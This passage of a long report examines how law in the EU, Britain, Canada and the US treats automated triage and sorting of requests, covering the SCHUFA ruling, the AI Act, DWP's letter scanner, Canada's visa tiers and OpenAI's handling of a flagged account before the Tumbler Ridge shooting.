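Finally, focusing on the last step draws attention away from the earlier steps that shaped it. An officer in Croydon had a third as much time for a green application as for a red one, so the tool influenced the decision even if the officer ignored the colour. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five.

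Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could turn all this into clear, fair and consistent rules. Two years later, the EU's highest court ruled on one version of the problem.

### A credit score that was itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other firms. After a lender turned her down, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

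The answer in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, was yes, if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges worked through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. They read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
- It must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the scores.
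- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role".

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank would have made the decision but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

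As a result, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The judges gave no threshold for "strongly", so another court could reach the opposite result about a score that banks often override. Palmiotto calls the case clear-cut and expects the test to be harder to apply elsewhere.

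A later ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

### Whether the reasoning reaches a priority label

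A triage label can affect both the final answer to a request and how long the requester waits for it. The SCHUFA test gives different results for these two effects.

Croydon's officers refused only about half of the red visit applications, far from "almost all cases". They granted nearly all the green ones, which does resemble the banks' behaviour, but a court would also need evidence that officers relied on the colour, which the grant rates can't provide.

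Applicants who got their visas had little reason to sue, but Article 22 may still apply to favourable decisions. Palmiotto cites Veale and Binns, who argue that the GDPR should cover good outcomes too because, unlike the EU's parallel rule for police, it isn't limited to "adverse" legal effects. This matters for systems that approve the easy cases and send the rest to staff. ETIAS, the EU's scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, works this way under its founding regulation. Software issues the travel authorisation if its checks find no match, and otherwise an official considers the application.

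A message's place in the queue is a stronger candidate for a decision in law. If an inbox is sorted by label, a "routine" label always sends a patient's message to the back, and nobody judges whether it belongs there. A nurse who opens Monday's message on Thursday may read it carefully, but can't undo the delay. If the message's place is the decision, it is solely automated, and the remaining question is whether the delay is significant.

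Under the European guidelines that Palmiotto summarises, an effect is significant if it could seriously change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it is prolonged or permanent, or if at its most extreme it excludes people or discriminates against them. A three-day wait would not qualify if the person needed a form, but it surely could if they had symptoms of a stroke.

There are two good arguments against stretching the ruling this far. First, the judges' worry about a gap depended on three parties being involved. A clinic that both sorts and answers its messages can explain its own label, at least if its supplier has told it how the software works. Second, the word "solely" in Article 22 would have no effect, because almost any process with a human at the end contains an automated step that a lawyer could call a decision. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*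 (Davis and Schwemer, 2023), published before the ruling, concedes this objection, although it argues that courts should treat recommendations and rankings as decisions if they lead to a particular result for someone.

A Dutch case came closer to triage than SCHUFA did. SyRI was a government system that combined data to pick out people who might be committing welfare fraud, and sent officials a "risk report" on them. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that campaigners argued that submitting a report was itself an automated decision. The court found that submitting a report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one. It declined to rule on whether Article 22 applied, but weighed the effect in assessing whether the legislation breached the right to private life.

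The case for applying Article 22 is strongest when a label determines whether anyone looks at the request, and weakest when staff read every request within a day.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act avoids the argument over "solely". Its main obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that:

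- evaluates and classifies emergency calls
- dispatches police, fire or medical services, or sets their priorities
- triages emergency patients.

Other entries cover software that filters job applications, helps officials examine visa or asylum applications, or evaluates whether people are eligible for public benefits.

A system on the list can still avoid high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Two of the four ways to qualify matter for triage. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, or a task that only prepares for a human assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow task. Taken alone, that example describes much triage software.

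But a system on the list can never use the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling, a term borrowed from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. In a visa office, a tool that separates passports from bank statements is sorting documents, but one that reads the same file and estimates whether the applicant will overstay is profiling. The second tool stays high-risk even if an officer decides every case. Software that estimates an emergency patient's risk from age and vital signs evaluates that person's health, so it is hard to see how it could use the exemption.

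Whether a system is on the list has to be settled first, because profiling only removes an exemption for systems already on it. If an EU country used a tool like DWP's letter scanner, the tool would probably count as profiling when it detects financial hardship or thoughts of suicide. But it may not be on the list, because it looks for people who need help and doesn't assess whether they qualify for a benefit.

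A second gap comes from the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs but not ones that only carry out rules written by people. The Home Office's visa tool was a series of yes/no questions. If staff wrote all of them, such a tool might fall outside the Act, although Article 22, which covers any automated processing of personal data, could still apply. Hildebrandt warned in 2022 that AI laws would miss simple decision-support systems for this reason.

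The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the test but are not binding. Classification depends on the use the supplier intends, as shown by its instructions, contracts and marketing. A clause excluding high-risk uses does not keep a system from being classified as high-risk if the rest of the sales material promotes those uses. A company that advertises a phone agent with examples of callers reporting chest pain could not rely on small print that rules out emergency triage.

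The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that, under the draft, a system made up of several AI tools may be high-risk as a whole if one of them has a listed use. A hospital phone agent that books appointments, answers parking questions and prioritises emergency patients could therefore be high-risk throughout. This gives suppliers a reason to sell the parts separately.

None of the high-risk obligations apply yet. They were due to apply to systems on the list from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Older systems are covered only once their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply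 by 2 August 2030 in any case. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) says the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Complying with the Act won't settle the Article 22 question. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that this oversight doesn't by itself take a system's output outside Article 22, because after SCHUFA a score can be an automated decision even if a trained person looks at it afterwards.

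### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new version, in force since 5 February 2026, lets organisations take significant decisions by software alone for most purposes. But they must tell people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest the decisions, and provide human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, described this as a move from a prohibition "to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026).

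The prohibition still applies to sensitive data, which includes health data. Software alone can't take a significant decision based on such data unless the person explicitly consents, or unless the decision is in the substantial public interest and is either required by a contract or required or authorised by law. Patients' messages nearly always concern health, so the relaxation helps clinics much less than shops.

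A decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and the Act requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft still subject to change, gives criteria that fit triage awkwardly for organisations:

- The human must be able to change the outcome, and must be involved before the decision takes effect on the person.
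- Spot checks are not sufficient, because the cases that nobody checks still have no human involvement.
- If similar decisions seriously affect some people and not others, the organisation should give everyone the safeguards unless it can reliably tell them apart.

A team that reads a random sample of its unflagged requests can estimate how many urgent ones it missed, but under the second criterion this doesn't count as human involvement in the requests it didn't read. The third criterion is the ICO's answer to one of the complications Binns and Veale raise, and it favours the claimant with the eviction.

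The closest official example to triage comes from recruitment, in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*.

| What happens to an applicant | Solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| Software rejects anyone whose score is below a pass mark | Yes |
| Software ranks the others. A manager interviews the top scorers and rejects the rest without considering every application | Yes, for those rejected |
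| A manager interviews an applicant and then decides | No |
| Software rejects anyone who answers "no" when asked if they can legally work in the UK | No, because a person set the rule |

The second row describes an unflagged pile that nobody reads. The manager sends the rejections, but the ICO looks at whether a human considered each application. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers told the regulator that managers reviewed scores and chose candidates themselves, but the evidence suggested that the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

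The last row could produce odd results. A phone menu that sends callers to a nurse if they press 1 for bleeding applies a rule that a person set. Software that analyses a caller's speech to assess whether the bleeding sounds serious evaluates personal information. The menu may be the worse triage tool, since it covers only the symptoms someone listed, but only the software could make an automated decision. DWP's journal software seems to be the second kind of tool, because a computer set the weights of its phrases, but DWP's staff review every message.

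The rule for police is looser. It covers only adverse effects, and a force can withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Kent Police's staff could keep a case open when the tool gave it a low score. If a force let software close such cases without human review, a victim might argue that losing any chance of an investigation is a significant adverse effect. For the intelligence services, the process need only give a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

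### What a Canadian court needed to see

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, uses a wider definition than Article 22. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid the directive just because an officer signs the decision letter. Departments must rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and the requirements for human involvement and explanation increase with the level.

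The directive binds departments, but a person who wants to know how software handled their own file may have to ask a court. *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024 FC 1554) concerned a self-employed 38-year-old from Iran who wanted to study in Canada. An officer refused the study permit, doubting that the applicant would leave afterwards. The reasons mentioned that the officer had processed the file with Chinook, a tool that lays out application details in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. The applicants, who included family members, argued that the government should have produced Chinook's records. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains why Justice Battista disagreed:

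| Record | Why the court did not need it |
|---|---|
| The officer's working notes | They showed the officer's thoughts, but the court reviews the reasons |
| Risk indicators | The case notes showed that none had been flagged, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were |
| The spreadsheet | Apart from the notes, it only arranged information from the main case system |

The applicants won anyway, because the refusal conflicted with the detailed evidence they supplied. Justice Battista also warned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice and could cause the government trouble in a later case.

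The judge accepted that risk indicators could raise a legitimate concern about bias if a data-mining tool supplied them. The outcome was partly due to the applicants challenging a refusal, which a court can compare with the evidence without knowing how the file reached the officer. Someone who challenged the sorting itself, for example because a label had added six months to their wait, would have a much better argument that the label was relevant.

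To challenge routing in court, applicants would first have to know about it. The Mehrara applicants could ask about Chinook because the officer had named it in the reasons. Reasons for a decision rarely mention how long the file waited or why, and an applicant who is still waiting has no reasons to read. *Administrative Law Matters* suggests that people who want to know how governments use such tools should turn to access-to-information requests and law reform instead of the courts.

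### High-impact AI in the United States

US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses and apply extra safeguards to those they class as "high-impact". A use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This test is close to the CJEU's "determining role" and harder to meet than the AI Act's "materially influencing". The White House budget office presumes that some kinds of use, many of them in law enforcement, are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular use isn't.

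The Department of Homeland Security often used its power to decide that an AI use presumed to be high-impact was not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department listed as high-impact, 108 that it didn't, and 46 for which it had overturned the presumption. In most of those 46 cases, its reason was that the software only supported a decision.

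A copy of the 2025 inventory data on an independent website labels ICE's tip-processing tool "Not high-impact". The tool has been in use since 2 May 2025. It runs on commercial language models supplied through Palantir, a data analysis company, with no further training on the agency's data. For each tip submitted online, it recommends a case category from a fixed list and writes a short summary that analysts see before the details. The summary is always in English, whatever language the sender used.

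DHS says the benefit is that staff can "more quickly identify and action tips recommended for urgent case categories". So the recommended category affects which tips staff act on first. The person with the most at stake is usually the one the tip is about, who doesn't know it exists. An analyst who can't read Persian relies on software to understand a Persian tip, starting with a summary and then, if they click a button, a translation.

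The department can fairly say that an analyst reads the tip and that the category is only a recommendation. Whether the output is a principal basis for what happens next depends on how often analysts change the category and what happens to tips in non-urgent categories. The entry gives no figures for either. The answer under the SCHUFA test would depend on the same facts.

Tools labelled high-impact must meet minimum requirements that do not apply to other tools. FedScoop reported that ICE's face-recognition app, which has this label, still needed an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or stop those uses.

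### Rights to reach a person

The GDPR and the British act give a right to human intervention only after an automated decision. Some consumer laws give people a right to contact a human whatever the software has decided:

- Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online services must give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools.
- Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has required firms that explain contracts through chatbots or similar tools to let the customer ask for a person.
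- Another directive, on consumer credit, gives borrowers the right to ask for a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. It applies from 20 November 2026.
- Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that bars large companies from relying on automated systems alone and sets a target of three minutes for answering most calls.

Most of these rights cover whether a customer can reach a person, but not how soon. Spain's time limit is useful because a company could otherwise satisfy these rights with a queue so long that few customers reach the end.

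These laws also don't cover most of the triage described so far. An English patient ringing a surgery is not a customer under any of them, and would have to rely on the rules about automated decisions. Emma, the phone system that some surgeries use, writes up the call for staff to read, so a person decides what happens to patients who finish the questions. A patient who gives up halfway has no decision to contest.

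## Who answers for a routing error

Someone may have to answer for a triage label even if no law treats it as a decision. Under a widely used definition that public administration scholar Mark Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an official or agency has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement on the official or agency, which may face consequences. An organisation that only publishes a description of its software does not meet this definition, because no particular forum can demand answers from it.

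A forum also needs some conduct to ask about before it can hold anyone to account. An official's refusal of a benefit has a date and a reason, but when software labels a letter about suicidal thoughts as a change of address, nobody has refused anything, and the claimant doesn't know there is anything to question.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related argument about politics. Other political scientists had measured power by who got their way when a council or committee made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping a matter from being considered, so that only questions that are safe for them come up. Critics objected that nobody can study a decision that was never made. That objection is weaker for triage software, because an organisation that logs its scores can look up which requests it set aside.

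The comparison is imperfect because Bachrach and Baratz had in mind people protecting their own interests, and nobody at DWP gains when the scanner misses a letter. But somebody chose the eight kinds of vulnerability the scanner looks for, and so decided, before any claimant had written, which problems would get early attention.

### The defence that sorting is not deciding

DWP can reasonably argue that its journal software makes no decisions. Staff review and answer every message, flagged or not, and an agent is "always the one to determine the next steps", according to DWP. The department also says the letter scanner neither makes nor influences decisions about who is entitled to a benefit.

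This defence shows that claimants will get an answer, but the software is meant to change how soon they get it. DWP names quicker responses as the journal software's key benefit, so it can hardly claim that slower ones do no harm.

DWP entered "N/A" under appeals and review in both tools' public records. It gave a reason only for the letter scanner, saying the output doesn't affect whether anyone gets a benefit or how much. It didn't mention other kinds of harm there. But the scanner looks for people at risk of suicide or domestic abuse, and missing one of them can do great harm even if their payments don't change.

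In DWP's favour, a formal appeal would do little for a claimant in danger, who needs help long before anyone could hear it. DWP would probably help more by telling claimants that software looks for urgent messages and sometimes misses them, and by giving them a number to ring.

### What claimants are told

Toth (2025) reported in *AI use for welfare system in doubt* that DWP did not tell claimants it was using AI to scan their letters. DWP wrote in an internal data protection assessment that the people whose letters it scanned "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" that DWP processed medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent.

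In the article, a government spokesperson defended short trial projects but did not address the secrecy. Six months later, someone asked in Parliament whether DWP tells claimants when it uses algorithmic tools to assess their claims. The minister Andrew Western answered more directly, referring to the department's privacy policy and adding that DWP does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

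That policy, DWP's *Personal information charter*, says that the department uses AI to deliver services and detect fraud, and that it profiles people, partly to direct calls to the right place and offer extra support. The passages on AI and profiling don't name any tools or mention letters, so a claimant could read them closely and still not guess that software had checked their letter for signs of suicidal thoughts. DWP published a fuller record of the scanner in November 2025, ten months after Toth's article, but a claimant would have to know to look for it.

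The charter does lead to a forum in Bovens' sense. Claimants can ask for a copy of their data, object to some kinds of processing, and complain to the ICO. Persistence seems to matter. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a study of freedom-of-information requests about automation at DWP, found that people who accepted the department's default refusals did not see the same information as those who complained to the regulator. Few claimants will complain to the regulator about a label they have never heard of.

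### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more about its visa triage than DWP has about its mail. It began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India with software in 2018, and extended the system to applications from all other countries in January 2022. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2022), in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, described the steps to a parliamentary committee:

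1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications, which go straight to an officer.
2. A model sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity.
3. The system automatically approves the eligibility of low-complexity applicants. An officer then checks whether they are admissible to Canada, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision.
4. An officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility for everyone else.

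The model is a decision tree, a series of if-then questions that software derives from past applications. Applications from people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, for example, are likely to count as simple. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system made the eligibility assessment of simple applications 87% faster.

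The system can approve eligibility, but it can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. The UK Home Office's colour ratings lacked this safeguard. However, an applicant outside the lowest tier still misses out on the faster route.

IRCC also sends a share of the automatically approved files for full human review. This can catch applicants whom the system should not have approved, but not simple applications that it wrongly put in a complex tier, where applicants wait longer needlessly. IRCC says in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that it regularly checks that its tools' results are consistent with full human reviews, but it gives no figures.

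The same page describes a similar tool for visitors who want to extend their stay. Officers approve most of the applications that the tool does not. For those people, the sorting may have affected only how long they waited. It can be right even so, since a file can need careful reading and still deserve approval. But IRCC could count how many of these files officers approved without asking for anything more. A large share would suggest that the fast route is too narrow.

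### What the impact assessment discloses

Canadian departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the assessment for visitor visas in *Is This Not Enough?*, a University of Toronto study. The form has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a written explanation, and 41 about ways to reduce it.

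The assessment gives the system an impact level of two out of four, or "moderate". It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts files and approves eligibility. It lists tests for bias, audit trails and a log of overrides, but often notes that the documents are not public. It covers gender bias but has little on bias by nationality or wealth. Das and colleagues also found little detail on which facts the model uses, what separates the tiers, or how a tier affects processing.

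The National Research Council, a government research body, wrote a more technical peer review in 2018. It praised the decision tree as transparent and approved of retraining the model every three months. It also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC declined because they would be harder to explain. The review was written before the directive that requires these assessments took effect, and about four years before the system covered the whole world.

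An officer who receives a file with its eligibility already approved knows how the system rated it, so the tier could influence the officer's decision. The assessment says it should not, because officers don't know the sorting rules and don't see the system's analysis. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, says that officers are trained not to assume that a file should be refused because a tool did not approve it, which suggests that they can tell when this has happened.

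The visitor visa system needed an assessment because it approves eligibility. If a tool only sorts applications, IRCC doesn't have to assess it. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that assign applications to officers, and marks the assessment "Not required" for four of them, including the one for study permits. A department can therefore avoid the assessment by classing a tool as one that only assigns files, even though Canada's directive covers software that only assists an official. According to the same briefing note to the minister, IRCC assesses all automated systems that support officers' decisions, which is true only if sorting doesn't count as support.

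### What applicants know

Das and colleagues then looked at what applicants could learn about their own cases. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, dating from June 2021 to September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three specific to visitor visas: refusals, delays, and when and how to apply.

The study's title comes from a post about a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover on the way to Japan. The friend had declared C$1,500 and was refused for insufficient assets. Other posters compared their waiting times with the official estimate, or asked whether a US visa would speed things up. One woman had applied for her parents to visit and been refused, then applied again when she became pregnant. The baby was due in November, and she worried that another refusal would count against her parents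 later.

The researchers describe three gaps between the official account and these experiences. Auditors can examine the model, but applicants have to guess the criteria from other applicants' results. IRCC presents the system as uniform, while applicants suspect that nationality or the visa office matters. The assessment rates the impact as moderate and reversible, although a visa that arrives after a wedding or a birth is of little use.

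The third gap is the most persuasive because it depends on the calendar, not on how the system works. The other two show what applicants believe, which could be mistaken. The three visitor visa topics made up only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. Reddit users don't represent all applicants, and deleted posts were missing. Most importantly, neither the posters nor the researchers could see how the system had sorted anyone's file. Officers made every refusal in these posts, and a staff shortage or a security check could have caused a delay. The study is good evidence that applicants can't tell what happened to them, but it can't show that the sorting was unfair to anyone.

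IRCC replied in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that officers assess every application fairly whatever the country of origin, and that its tools don't make or alter decisions. According to its website, however, some of the tools make decisions to approve all or part of an application. The department also pointed out that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

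Neither right applies to the tier. The lawyer Yameena Ansari told the outlet that applicants have no formal way to challenge it, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether software sorted their file. Applicants who are refused can also go to the Federal Court, as those in the Mehrara case did, but applicants who are still waiting have no refusal to take there. IRCC keeps the sorting rules secret to prevent fraud, which is a fair reason not to publish them but a weaker reason not to tell applicants their tier, at least after the decision.

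### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty a name in 1980: the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a result, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it, even if everyone's part is known. Suppose DWP's scanner misses a letter from someone who later comes to harm. Based on how the department divides the work, each group could give an honest reply that points to somebody else:

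| Group | What they control | What they could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, mainly from Accenture | The wording of the labels and the thresholds | DWP's project managers supervised our work |
| DWP's managers | Whether to put the tool into use | Our reviews identified no key risk |
| Analytics team | Checking the daily list and passing cases on | The letter was never on our list |
| Benefit office staff | What happens to the letter | It reached us as a change of address |

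DWP names its Head of Digital Channels as the scanner's senior owner, so a forum would know whom to summon. Responsibility for the journal software is simpler to trace because DWP built and maintains it without an outside supplier. The last person in the chain can also correct an error in the journal by adding a missing flag.

In Canada, the minister's briefing note says that the officers who refuse applications "remain accountable for outcomes". They don't know the rules used to route files to them, so they could explain a refusal but not a six-month wait. They may not have much time to explain either. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers appear to spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, based on internal figures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because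 they take the blame for a system they barely control, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Noora Health, whose software picks out symptoms and then applies written rules, divides the work more usefully, by type of error. Clinicians correct rules that are too narrow and add phrases missing from the vocabulary, while engineers handle cases where the language model misreads a message. This works because staff can see which step went wrong.

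Mistakes by DWP's scanner are harder to trace, but the department could keep the output of each stage and make one team responsible for bad scans, another for excessive redaction, and a third for the thresholds. It would also need someone to take responsibility for errors that no team covers, such as missing a kind of vulnerability that isn't on the list.

A clinician who widens a rule after a routing error protects later patients, but this is only part of answering for the error. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, also requires someone outside the team who can ask why the rule was too narrow and act on the answer.

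### An alert that reached staff but not the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that the company confirmed it had found the account through "automated tools and human investigations". OpenAI had considered telling the police but concluded that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to the Associated Press report in 1News' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

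According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Israel National News, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided there was no imminent risk of serious harm.

The software correctly flagged the conversations, and the alert reached people who could act on it. They chose not to pass it on, much as FBI staff closed the tip about the Parkland gunman. OpenAI's leaders may have applied the threshold correctly, in which case the fault lay in the threshold. The company has since changed its procedures and told Canada's AI minister that it would have informed the police under the new ones (CP24, 2026). Software did fail later, when the user got round the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

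It is harder to judge whether the original decision was unreasonable. Like any cut-off, the threshold involves a trade-off, because lowering it means reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone. To weigh this trade-off, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed and how many of those users turned out to be dangerous. It is also impossible to know whether the police would have prevented the shooting.

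OpenAI now has to answer to outside bodies, though they became involved only after eight people had died. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will look at the role of AI and at access to weapons and mental health services, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In September the province sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses it of not delivering promised reforms. A court can ask who made the decision, when, and on what grounds.

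### Five questions for any triage system

An organisation can settle most of this before anything goes wrong by answering five questions. The table applies them to the cases above.

| | DWP's letter scanner | DWP's journal software | Canada's visitor visas | OpenAI's account review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criterion? | DWP and Accenture | DWP's data scientists, using flags from staff | IRCC officers, and a model trained on past applications | OpenAI |
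| Is the sender told? | Only in general terms, in the charter | Only in general terms, in the charter | Not which tier they are in | OpenAI banned the account, but did not warn the police |
| Can the label be contested? | No | Not by the claimant, though staff can change it | No, only a refusal can | Not by the people at risk, who knew nothing about it |
| Are misses measured? | No published figures | Yes, but the published recall may be too high | IRCC samples wrong approvals, but describes no such check for needless delays | This one came to light after the attack |
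| Who must answer? | Head of Digital Channels, as owner. The ICO can investigate | The service owner in Working Age Services. The ICO can investigate | Officers for refusals, and only the department as a whole for tiers | The company, to an inquest and a court |
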